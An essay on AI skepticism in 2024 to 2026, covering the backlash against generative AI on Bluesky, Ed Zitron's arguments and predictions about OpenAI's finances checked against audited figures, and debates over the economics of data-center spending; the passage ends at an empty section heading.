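# Ed Zitron, Bluesky and the skeptics of the AI industry, 2024 to 2025

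## How Bluesky turned against generative AI

Bluesky is a social network for short public posts that looks and works much like Twitter, which became X in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it got a reputation as a place where people disliked generative AI and doubted that the companies selling it would ever earn back what they were spending. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or video, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The dislike and the doubt often go together, but a person can have one without the other. An illustrator who objects that an image generator learned from her drawings may have no opinion about OpenAI's finances, and an investor who thinks AI spending is a bubble may use ChatGPT every day. An AI-industry skeptic is someone who doubts that generative AI is as useful or as profitable as its makers say. Skeptics disagree with AI safety advocates, who think AI is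 or will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and with accelerationists, who think AI is powerful and mostly good and want it built faster.

The best-known skeptic of these years was Ed Zitron, a British-born writer who runs a public relations firm, EZPR. He writes a newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, and has hosted a podcast, *Better Offline*, since February 2024. His central claim is that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spends far more than its business can bring in. EZPR has had AI companies among its clients, which is awkward for a critic of the industry but doesn't affect whether his arithmetic is right. He made most of his long arguments in the newsletter and the podcast, and they circulated on Bluesky and elsewhere.

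### The platform and the people who joined it

Posts on Bluesky are public, and the company sends them all out in a live data feed, the "firehose", which outsiders can copy without asking permission. In late 2024, by contrast, X added a $15,000 fine to its terms for any account that viewed a million posts in a day, as Bhaskar (2024) reported for the site Notebookcheck. Bluesky users can also share lists of accounts, and anyone who subscribes to a blocklist mutes or blocks every account on it at once, including accounts they have never come across.

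Bluesky opened by invitation in February 2023 and to everyone a year later. *The Rise of Bluesky* (Seckin, Silva and colleagues, 2025) traced its growth in bursts. Two of them followed directly from Brazil's block of X at the end of August 2024 and X's announcement in October that people would be able to see the posts of users who had blocked them. Another followed the US election in November. By the end of January 2025 Bluesky had 30 million accounts, of which about 15 percent were active on a given day. Most of the Brazilians seem to have gone back to X once Brazil lifted the ban, while the people who joined after the election stayed more active.

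Bluesky's users were also politically lopsided. In *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all activity on the network from December 2024 to May 2025 and used a language model to classify each user's stance from up to ten of their posts or reposts. Among roughly 990,000 users who took part in discussion of the Trump administration, 82 percent opposed it and 1 percent supported it. The figures for Elon Musk, who owns X, were almost the same.

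Many of the newcomers were artists, and the company courted them. On November 15, 2024, the day X's new terms began to let third parties train AI on users' posts, Bluesky posted a promise, quoted in Engadget's *The suddenly hot Bluesky says it won't train AI on your posts*: "We do not use any of your content to train generative AI". It added that it had no intention of doing so, though it did use AI to help with moderation. Digital Trends' *Bluesky has 'no intention' to train generative AI on user content* reported that the network had gained its 16 millionth user that morning.

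Bluesky's promise covered only its own actions. Emily Liu, a spokesperson, told The Verge that outside companies could still crawl the posts. She compared the situation to robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, which crawlers can ignore. Someone who had just left X over its AI terms could easily have missed this limit.

### The dataset of one million posts

Eleven days later, on Tuesday, November 26, Daniel van Strien announced on Bluesky that he had put one million posts from the firehose on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He was a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The dataset included each post's text, time and author. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported the release that evening and quoted its description, which offered the data for "machine learning research and experimentation". Van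 Strien had ruled out some uses, such as building bots or extracting personal information about users.

Hundreds of angry replies followed. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, the engineer Eugene Yan recorded profanity, accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Within 12 hours van Strien had taken the dataset down and apologized, writing that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Users added Hugging Face staff and other people who posted about AI, including Yan, to blocklists.

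The researcher withdrew the file because of the objections, but people who did not care about them published far more posts. Within a day a developer released two million, and Bluesky suspended and then reinstated that developer's account. By the following week 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* had found a set of eight million and another of 298 million, with at least six more like them on Hugging Face. Some of this was trolling. The person who posted the set of 298 million included an imaginary dialogue in its description to mock anyone who might complain.

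The critics had a better case than the word "stolen" suggests. The blog essay *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that having access to material online is different from having permission to use it. That claim is compatible with Yan's correct point that nobody had broken into anything, and with the point made by others in the AI community that a million or two short posts count for very little in training a large language model. Website owners let search engines copy their pages because they wanted readers to find them. Companies later changed the terms by using the same kind of crawling to collect material for generative models. On this view, it makes little difference to the writer of a post whether X trains on it or a stranger trains on a copy from Bluesky, since someone else may profit from the model either way. The essay proposes attaching a signal to each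 user's posts and passing legislation to make AI companies obey it.

Deletion is arguably the stronger ground for objecting. A person who deletes a post from Bluesky cannot delete it from a file that strangers have already downloaded. Bluesky's developer guidelines required services to offer a way to remove content on request, and commenters cited that rule against the two-million-post copy. Yan pointed to a set of 235 million posts that academics had published six months earlier to show how small van Strien's was. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because those researchers had anonymized the posts and explained how to request exclusion. Perhaps, too, hardly anyone on Bluesky had heard of their dataset. The law was less clear. Neil Brown, a lawyer whom 404 Media consulted, rejected the idea that European data protection law leaves public posts free for anyone to use, but said that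 whether the law applied depended partly on where the people involved were.

Yan also tried to work out who the critics were by reading the hostile comments and visiting a sample of the accounts. He identified two groups. People in the first explicitly objected to having their words or art used to train AI. They included at least a dozen writers, artists and musicians, some with "no AI" in their profiles. People in the second posted adult material and may have worried about copies they could not delete. The two groups made up only 10 to 20 percent of the accounts criticizing the dataset. Most of the rest had ordinary profiles and posted about everyday life.

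If that is right, the usual explanation, that Bluesky was full of angry artists, accounts for a minority of the anger. The count is rough, though, since an illustrator can have a bland profile. Yan was also involved in the dispute by then. He had started his own list of abusive anti-AI accounts, which one of the people on it shared with about 20,000 followers.

### Departures, arguments and Attie

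Some people who worked on AI told Yan that they were pausing on Bluesky or had lost interest in joining. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about practical uses of AI, cut back his posts there in May 2025. In June the investor Mark Cuban, who had supported the network until then, complained that it had grown "ruder and more hateful". Lake (2025) reported in *Bluesky is backfiring* that Cuban thought a lack of diversity of thought was pushing users back to X. His complaint was about the network's general tone, so it hardly counts as a story about AI.

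Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime blogger, stayed on Bluesky and posted a series of threads in September 2025 arguing for a more nuanced discussion of AI. The developer Manton Reece admired the effort but thought it hopeless. He wrote that debate had become counterproductive, and that "all the AI researchers" were still on X and would not move to a place where people would only criticize them.

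These stories are about a few prominent people, who get more abuse than most users. But they suggest how the network could have become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. People who liked AI met hostility and posted less, so newcomers saw fewer of them. Blocklists would speed this up, since subscribers stop seeing people they have never argued with.

Bluesky itself met this hostility in late March 2026, when its founder, Jay Graber, and its chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, presented an app called Attie at a conference for developers. Graber had stepped down as chief executive that month. Attie's users describe in ordinary language the kind of posts they want, and a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude builds a feed to match. Attie did not obviously break the promise of 2024, because it was a separate app and used an existing model to sort posts rather than training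 one on them. Few people on Bluesky cared about this distinction. Tangermann's *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* quotes replies such as "Cool! How do we block it?" When someone told Graber that users did not want it, she answered, "then don't use it — it's a separate app."

Within a day, Attie's account had become the second most blocked on the network, behind only that of JD Vance, the US vice president. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* put the count for March 31 at 142,695 blocks and 2,259 followers. Several popular AI blocklists had added Attie, so an unknown share of the blocks came from people who had subscribed to a list months before and had not chosen to block Attie themselves. Only people at the conference could use the test version, so nearly everyone who blocked Attie had never tried it. The number of blocks was also less than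 half a percent of the 30 million accounts Bluesky had at the start of 2025.

Some of the opposition had little to do with AI itself. In *The Marshmallow Test*, Trezy, a developer who attended the presentation, accused Bluesky of being willing to "eat its young", meaning the outside developers whose projects the presentation had just praised. One of those projects, Graze, already let users build custom feeds.

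Bluesky kept developing Attie, and in October 2026 extended it to build websites, games, polls and small social apps from a written prompt, according to Webrazzi's *Bluesky'ın yapay zeka aracı Attie ile web sitesi, oyun ve uygulama oluşturulabilecek* (2026). The German technology site heise online noted in *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) that Bluesky preferred to advertise the new version on X rather than to its own users. The arguments were still going on at the end of that month. In *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, a long post that took a couple of weeks to write, the user dame.is thought that many participants had "lost the plot" or had never known what it was.

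### How far Bluesky was a hub

People often call Bluesky a hub of AI skepticism. There is fairly good evidence that opinion there leaned heavily toward skepticism, but hardly any that skeptical arguments started there and spread outward. Zitron's case is evidence against the latter, since he made his main arguments elsewhere.

The broadest data on opinion again come from Salloum and colleagues. Of the ten political topics they followed, AI was one of the smaller ones, with about 170,000 users. Their model classed 72 percent of those users as neutral, 27 percent as on one side and 2 percent as on the other, so more than nine in ten of those who took a side took the same one. The published figures do not name the sides, but the 27 percent are very probably the critics, because one of the clusters of posts that led the researchers to the topic was about worries and criticisms of AI. The users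 classed as neutral probably include some quiet critics too, because the model tended to give that label to posts that only repeated a headline.

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied the question in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* using starter packs, which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. They searched for packs related to AI and sorted the members into groups.

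| Group | Accounts | Share posting about DeepSeek, January–February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Artists with a no-AI stance | 2,398 | 1.2% |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% |
| General AI interest | 1,322 | 21.1% |
| Activists against AI | 588 | 16.0% |
| Activists for AI | 349 | 19.8% |
| Artists who use AI | 277 | 4.3% |

The declared opponents outnumber the declared supporters by nearly five to one. But the research and general-interest groups together are slightly larger than the opponents, which is hard to reconcile with Reece's remark that all the researchers were on X. He may still have been right about where the conversation was, since being in a starter pack does not prove that someone still posts. More surprisingly, the last column shows that almost none of the no-AI artists mentioned DeepSeek by name. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and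 the news cut the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia by about $590 billion in a day. This was an ideal occasion for anyone who thought AI investment was a bubble to say so. The artists' objection to AI seems to have been real and settled, but to have had little to do with following the industry or its finances.

None of these researchers measured Bluesky and X in the same way, which would be the natural test. *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) comes closest, comparing Bluesky with Donald Trump's network, Truth Social. Brooks and Dupuis had OpenAI's GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 posts about AI on each network and score their sentiment. They reported that 64 percent of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative", against 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader then pointed out that their chart seemed to put the 64 percent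 under "somewhat negative", and that Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis conceded that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory" but stood by one finding, that Bluesky had almost no posts in favor of AI, which fits the other studies. The pair also found that Bluesky users mostly treated AI as hype and ridiculed AI safety advocates, who were taken more seriously on Truth Social.

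Counts like these show which way people leaned but little about why. In the summer of 2026, a Princeton group interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network of independently run servers, for *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited through public posts on both networks and emails to people from earlier studies, and required at least a year's use. Eight of the 20 used only Bluesky, four used only Mastodon and eight used both, and 12 had some technical experience with the networks. Each participant discussed seven possible uses of generative AI: writing a post from bullet points, making an image to go with a post, shortening a post, correcting its grammar, summarizing a feed, choosing posts for a feed, and helping users work out what they wanted to see.

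Hardly anyone gave the same answer to all seven. One participant was happy for AI to shorten an announcement but not a post in which someone had "poured out" their heart. Others asked who owned the model, whether they could turn the feature off, or whether its makers had paid for their training data. One started with "AI bad!" and said by the end that the discussion had changed their view, while another kept much the same position.

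Interviews with twenty volunteers can show that such conditional views exist on these networks and what the conditions are like, but not how common the views are. The study may overstate them, because someone who spends an hour discussing AI with a researcher is probably more patient about it than someone who replies to Graber with an insult. The interviewers also asked what changes might alter each person's opinion, which tends to encourage a conditional answer.

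Still, the interviews suggest that the reaction to Attie may not have been simple hatred of AI. One participant thought that letting people describe the feed they wanted, and adjust it in conversation, was "mostly good" as long as users controlled it rather than a company with a profit motive. Graber described Attie in similar terms. The number of blocks doesn't show why people blocked Attie. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that they may have objected to its dependence on Anthropic or its use of data from across the network, or may simply have seen no need for it when custom feeds already existed.

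## Zitron's argument that OpenAI could not pay its way

Zitron made his case against OpenAI in long newsletter articles from July 2024 onward. He worked mostly from figures obtained by reporters at The Information and The New York Times, and later from documents he received directly. He argued that the models cost more to run as more people used them, that customers did not pay enough to cover this, and that nobody would pay much more later because the models had stopped getting better. He concluded that OpenAI would have to keep raising larger and larger sums until investors refused. A reader could reject his technical claim that the models had stopped improving and still accept everything he wrote about money.

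### The case as he made it in 2024

Zitron's *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, from July 2024, starts with The Information's estimate that OpenAI would lose $5 billion that year. The company was on course to spend nearly $4 billion renting Microsoft's servers, up to $3 billion training new models and perhaps $1.5 billion on staff, against revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Zitron guessed that it would need to raise $20 billion in two years "to even stay in the game", and another $20 billion to get any further. The largest funding round of the previous decade was the $14 billion raised by the Chinese payments company Ant Group. He expected OpenAI to manage one more huge round, but thought it "very, very unlikely" to manage several.

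Zitron thought growth would not solve the problem. Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. A chatbot has to do new computing for every answer, which the industry calls inference, so more users need more chips. In the autumn of 2024, Zitron wrote in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* that OpenAI "currently spends $2.35 to make $1". Only about 3 percent of the people using its services paid for them. Google and Facebook earn money from users who pay nothing by showing them advertisements, but heavy users of the free ChatGPT only added to OpenAI's costs. Zitron suspected that the heaviest users were also the most likely to subscribe, so subscriptions might lose money too. OpenAI could raise its prices, but other companies had built products on its models at prices he believed were below cost, and many of them could not afford an increase. He called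 this the "subprime AI crisis".

The $2.35 is total spending divided by revenue, so it includes training and salaries, and as an average it is a poor guide to what one more subscriber costs. If OpenAI could double its sales without training anything new, the figure would fall sharply. But Zitron also argued that the main chatbots were close to interchangeable. If he was right, OpenAI could not stop training without losing its customers to competitors that continued, which would make research a running cost like any other. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on exactly how much OpenAI spends to answer a query.

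Zitron doubted that a much better product would rescue OpenAI. In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, published in September 2024, he wrote that large language models had "effectively plateaued". OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and he called it a "big, stupid magic trick". When he asked it how many US states have an A in their names, it listed 37, wrongly including Mississippi. It also counted two Rs in "strawberry" instead of three. He thought such faults were permanent because models produce probable answers without knowing anything. He argued that eliminating their made-up answers would take "new branches of mathematics", and that developers were running out of text to train on.

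In July 2024 Zitron argued that OpenAI could not last more than a few years without technical breakthroughs and extraordinary financing, though he said he was not predicting its certain collapse. He was less restrained a year later in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, where Zitron (2025) described an industry in which "everybody but NVIDIA and consultancies lose money".

### The payments to Microsoft

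In November 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gave OpenAI's inference bill at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and its revenue-share payments to Microsoft for every quarter from the start of 2024 to September 2025. The revenue share entitles Microsoft to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If the payments were 20 percent of revenue, the $493.8 million total for 2024 implies revenue of $2.469 billion.

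| Period | Revenue share paid | Implied revenue | Revenue in press reports | Azure inference bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.77 billion |
| January–June 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion | $5.02 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $411.1 million | $2.06 billion | – | $3.65 billion |

OpenAI spent $1.53 on inference for every dollar of implied revenue in 2024 and $2.00 in the first nine months of 2025, so the business would have been getting worse as it grew. Inference alone used up even the higher revenue given in press reports. Zitron wrote "at least" in front of most of his implied revenues and admitted more than once that he could not reconcile them with what others had reported. He also wrote that he could see no path for OpenAI to reach its projected $13 billion in revenue for 2025.

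One problem is that Microsoft and OpenAI owed each other money. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers and owes OpenAI a share of those sales, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. *OpenAI Microsoft Payment*, a news site's rewrite of TechCrunch's report on the documents, said the leaked payments were Microsoft's share minus what it owed OpenAI. If OpenAI owes $200 million on a billion dollars of revenue and Microsoft owes it $60 million, the net payment is $140 million. Dividing that by 0.2 gives revenue of $700 million, which is $300 million too low. Zitron had listed the return payments among the things his figures might be missing.

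Seven months later Zitron obtained a much better source. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, he published figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 had been $3.7 billion, as the press had reported, so the estimate he had reached by division was a third too low. Revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, the total he had seen no way for the company to reach.

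The return payments probably explain only part of the error. A fifth of the $4.3 billion reported for the first half of 2025 would be $860 million, about $405 million more than OpenAI paid. But *OpenAI, adding it up*, a commentary on the accounts by Cape Fear Advisors, puts Microsoft's payments to OpenAI at only $303 million for all of 2025. Unless the accounts leave out some of what Microsoft owed, part of OpenAI's revenue must have been exempt from the 20 percent share, or OpenAI must have paid some of the share later.

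The inference bill is also harder to interpret than it looked. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) reported that the accounts put OpenAI's cost of revenue, the amount it spent on supplying customers, at $7.5 billion for all of 2025. That is less than the $8.67 billion Azure inference bill for nine months. Cape Fear Advisors found that $10.59 billion of the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 went under research and development, and about $6.6 billion under everything else. So if the two sets of documents count the same payments, OpenAI must have booked at least $2 billion of its inference as research. This is plausible, because researchers also run models to test them or generate training data. In that case, Zitron was comparing revenue with a bill that covered more than answering customers.

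Under the accounts' own classification of costs, OpenAI had about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of revenue. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, about 30 percent of revenue remained after inference, and roughly nothing after staff, sales and other running costs, even before research and Microsoft's share. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "profitable on inference". Zitron replied in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* that nothing in Microsoft's financial disclosures, which pointed to a $12 billion loss at OpenAI in one quarter, supported this. But a total loss includes research, so it doesn't show whether inference was profitable. Altman was probably right about inference in the narrow sense, though the company as a whole was still losing billions of dollars.

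Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came as credits for Microsoft's own cloud, which Zitron compared to an airline investing in a company by giving it air miles. Credits let a company run up costs without spending cash. OpenAI seems to have used them mainly for training and to have paid for inference mostly in cash, so the inference bill was more pressing. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, but it burned only $8.5 billion in cash, a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). Credits may be part of the reason for the difference. In November 2025 Zitron could not reconcile his documents with a forecast burn of $9 billion, which turned out to be about right.

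The June accounts nonetheless contain the best evidence for his side. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19.18 billion on research and development. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, worse than the $2.35 he had complained about. In 2024 he had mocked OpenAI's forecasts of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 and $100 billion by 2029 as "so egregious that I am surprised it's not some kind of financial crime". He calculated then that reaching the 2025 figure would cost more than $27 billion. OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue forecast but spent more than even Zitron had expected.

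The trend in OpenAI's finances depends on the measure used. Fortune (2026) put the company's 2024 costs at $12.48 billion, or $3.37 per dollar of revenue, a ratio that improved in 2025. Zitron's headline about losses rising nearly eightfold refers to the net loss, which went from $5.09 billion to about $38.5 billion. A very large non-cash adjustment connected with OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company inflated the second figure. The operating loss is a better guide, and it grew by a factor of about 2.4 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.5.

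### Luu's review of the predictions

By early September 2026 the programmer and essayist Dan Luu had published a review of Zitron's forecasts, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu had seen a post mocking the forecasts on an accelerationist Reddit forum and wondered whether its author had picked the worst ones. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the articles it linked to. Luu then removed items that ChatGPT seemed to have misread, unfalsifiable claims and claims too obvious to be worth scoring, and judged only predictions whose deadlines had passed.

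Zitron's record on predictions was very poor. Google forecast that its Gemini app would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, and he called the number so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it. Gemini reached 750 million. He said that Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, was dying and that even $10 billion was not a plausible price for it. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026", according to the review quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron also called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

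Luu did defend Zitron on one point. The Reddit post said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the article and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction had not been proved wrong. Luu still left it out of the scoring, because a company that everyone expects to lose money must either raise more or close.

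That criticism is fair to the simple either-or argument, but a little harsh on the July 2024 version, in which Zitron said OpenAI would need twenty billion dollars in two years. The sum sounded extravagant then, but OpenAI went on to raise several times as much. Zitron understood how much money the company would need better than many people who were friendlier to it, but he was wrong about whether investors would provide it.

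The list came from ChatGPT, so it isn't a random sample, and some of the misses count the same error more than once because Zitron repeats himself. Luu also expected the review to contain mistakes, and corrected an item about GPT-5 after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5. But the main results don't depend on the sampling, because Zitron's predictions about Gemini's users and Cursor's price can be checked against the record, and neither was close.

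Luu also quotes a finding by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked the spreadsheet Zitron used to estimate the 2025 revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. It left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one, and skipped the rest of October. Another reader noticed a February 30. Zitron had estimated $3.6 billion and suggested that something was odd about the company's own numbers, but correcting the dates removed the oddity. He was more cautious with the Microsoft documents, but in both cases he got a surprising answer and suspected the company before ruling out an error in the calculation.

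### Zitron's replies, and what the models could do by 2026

Zitron has not conceded much. In a passage Luu quotes, he stood by his prediction but wrote that putting dates on such things was of little use and that he would rather describe what the bubble's bursting would involve. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated forecasts afterward. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, Zitron said he had learned a lot in those two years. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, found this answer too easy, since the mistakes Luu documented continued up to November 2025. Heer, a technology blogger who also worries about AI spending, thinks the press should go to more careful critics.

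In the same interview Zitron estimated that large language models, without the "insane financialization", were "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". By the end of September 2026 OpenAI alone was selling at a yearly pace of nearly $50 billion. Zitron could answer that investors' money inflates such numbers, and there is some evidence for this. About 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft and SoftBank, which both own part of it, and some of its other customers are presumably start-ups spending their own investors' money. But investors' money would have to account for far more than 9 percent of OpenAI's sales for the rest to fall below his figure for the whole industry. Zitron restated the argument that year in broader and angrier terms in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, which called the bubble "a psyop, a melodrama, a financial crisis".

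Zitron also continued to argue that generative AI was barely improving. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". According to Luu, Zitron had admitted by the middle of 2026 that there had been limited improvement in the models.

AI had improved substantially by 2026. Luu describes using it that year to write a new engine for searching text by pattern, including a compiler that turns each pattern into machine code, and then to build the engine into a modified version of a popular search tool to make the tool run faster on Luu's own machine. The project took minutes of human time. Luu estimates that before language models it would have cost more than a million dollars in programmers' pay. AI video was also good enough by then to be taking over low-budget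 commercial production, and progress in mathematics and the sciences had been very fast.

Zitron's prediction was wrong, and so were his reasons for it. He was right that models invent things, but wrong to think that this capped what they could do. A program that writes faulty code can run it, detect the error and try again until the tests pass, and Luu had noted in 2024 that even a simple loop of this kind made AI code halfway decent. The shortage of text mattered less than Zitron thought because developers can set a model tasks with checkable answers and train it on its successes. He had described this method himself in his article on o1, but he took it as a sign of weakness that OpenAI demonstrated it only on problems with a definite right answer. Much valuable work, including much of programming, has answers that a computer can check.

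In his financial argument, Zitron relied on the plateau to explain why revenue would stop growing. In July 2024 he wrote that OpenAI could not reach the $10 billion in annual revenue it needed without replacing "entire chunks of the labor force". OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion the next year, but the company was still not profitable.

### The money at the end of 2026

OpenAI's funding round of March 2026, led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, was nearly nine times the size of the Ant Group round that Zitron had used for comparison. In June, Fortune put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion. Zitron had also doubted in 2024 that the company could ever sell shares to the public, which would have left its investors with no obvious way to get their money out. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering on June 8, 2026, and by the start of November Tsai was writing about Anthropic's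 S-1, the document a US company files before such an offering.

In October OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $20 billion lower than it had previously indicated, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). It had indicated $70 billion for September, and the new figure was just under $50 billion. Blake argues that this was a change of method rather than a collapse in sales, which seems right, and $50 billion was still nearly four times OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. But the defense is awkward because Zitron had complained in November 2025 that OpenAI never explained how it calculated annualized revenue, and had warned that companies in general can be "really creative" with such figures.

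The news in December was worse for OpenAI because it concerned sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue had been flat for two months and was almost a fifth below the company's own forecast for the last quarter of the year. The main reason given was the weak debut of its model GPT-6.2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). If one disappointing model can stop growth, OpenAI has to keep paying for research at roughly the present rate, as Zitron's point about interchangeable chatbots implied. However, OpenAI said that its advertising business was growing rapidly, whereas Zitron's comparison with Google and Facebook had assumed that it would earn nothing from free users of ChatGPT.

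Two months of flat sales are not enough to show that he was right about demand. His claim that OpenAI would depend on investors for years is better supported, because it matches the company's own projections. According to the Financial Times figures that Blake cites, OpenAI is projected to use about $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 through 2030, more than twice what it raised in the record round of March.

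## Data-center spending and the MIT report of August 2025

OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so other companies buy the chips and build the data centers. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run huge data centers for themselves and their customers. Their spending on buildings and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. In the summer of 2025, several finance commentators began asking how AI could ever earn it back. Not all of them shared Zitron's doubts about the technology. One used AI in his daily work and called it the future.

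### The size of the boom

In July 2025 Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, cited an analyst's estimate that capital spending on AI might reach about 2 percent of US GDP that year. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Kedrosky added that spending on AI data centers, relative to the economy, was around a fifth of railroad spending at its peak and was rising quickly. But railroads last for a century, while AI data centers need new hardware every few years. A month later, in *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything*, he compared AI spending to a golden retriever left alone in a room full of food bowls.

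The 2 percent figure overstates what the companies themselves paid because it includes a multiplier, which counts the further spending that each dollar sets off. In November, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) estimated AI infrastructure spending at 1.6 percent of GDP, compared with 1.2 percent for the telecom bubble and 6 percent for the railroads.

Kedrosky went further in December, in an interview Krugman (2025) published as *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*. He said AI capex had supplied more than half of US growth in the first half of the year and had arguably kept the country out of recession. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thought the impact of AI capex had been overhyped. One reason for caution is that many of the chips are imported, so GDP counts them as investment and then subtracts them as imports. Krugman had also concluded that the official statistics don't separate AI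 investment from other investment well enough to measure it. Still, US investment does seem to depend on AI spending. In February 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reported the conclusion in its title from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics.

If so much growth depends on AI spending, a collapse would do a lot of damage. Its likelihood depends on what the data centers earn.

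### What the data centers have to earn

Harris Kupperman, a hedge fund manager, tried to work out the revenue required. In August 2025, writing as Kuppy in *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*, he compared AI to the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s. Global Crossing laid cables that people still use, but it went bankrupt because it had overestimated what customers would pay.

Kupperman put data-center spending for 2025 at $400 billion and the average useful life of the assets at ten years. Spreading the cost evenly over that life gives depreciation of $40 billion a year. He used a gross margin of 25 percent, so a quarter of revenue is left to cover depreciation after electricity, staff and other running costs. The owners therefore need $160 billion in revenue a year to break even. He thought the industry was taking in $15 billion to $20 billion. To earn a 20 percent return as well, the owners would need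 another $80 billion in profit each year, which would raise the required revenue to $480 billion.

Kupperman's ten-year figure is inconsistent with his own assumptions. He assumed that land and buildings made up a quarter of the cost and lasted 30 years, power and cooling systems made up 40 percent and lasted ten, and chips made up the rest and lasted three to five. Depreciating each part separately gives $47 billion to $66 billion a year in depreciation, and break-even revenue of $189 billion to $264 billion.

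A month later, after talking to more than two dozen senior people in the business, he decided he had been too generous. In *An AI Addendum* he cut his estimate of the average life of the whole data center to between three and five years and raised the break-even figure to between $320 billion and $480 billion, though his formula gives $533 billion at three years.

| Average useful life | Yearly depreciation on $400 billion | Break-even revenue at a 25% margin | Break-even revenue at a 50% margin |
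|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $40 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 years | $80 billion | $320 billion | $160 billion |
| 4 years | $100 billion | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| 3 years | $133 billion | $533 billion | $267 billion |

Kupperman admitted that his only basis for the 25 percent margin was that "It just sounds right". It is probably too low. OpenAI kept about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 after the cost of serving its customers, which already included rent for the chips. The margin before depreciation, including the chip owners' depreciation, should be higher still, unless OpenAI recorded much of its customers' computing as research. The method is therefore sound, but the answer could be $80 billion or more than six times that.

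Kupperman was less convincing when he wrote that there "never can be enough revenue". His comparisons were Netflix, with $39 billion a year, and Microsoft's Office 365, with $95 billion. But a company that uses AI in place of skilled labor will compare its price with a salary, and the world spends trillions on skilled salaries. When one fund made this argument to him, he agreed that it would happen eventually, but thought current chips would be obsolete by then, since AI could not yet "count to 7". AI improved much faster than that remark suggests he expected. The resulting revenue is very hard to predict. In a 2026 working paper, Wachter and Wachter used the range of industry forecasts to derive between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

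Kupperman also disclosed that his funds held a few bets against AI. This financial interest matters less because he had published his reasoning in enough detail for anyone to check.

### Burry and the life of a chip

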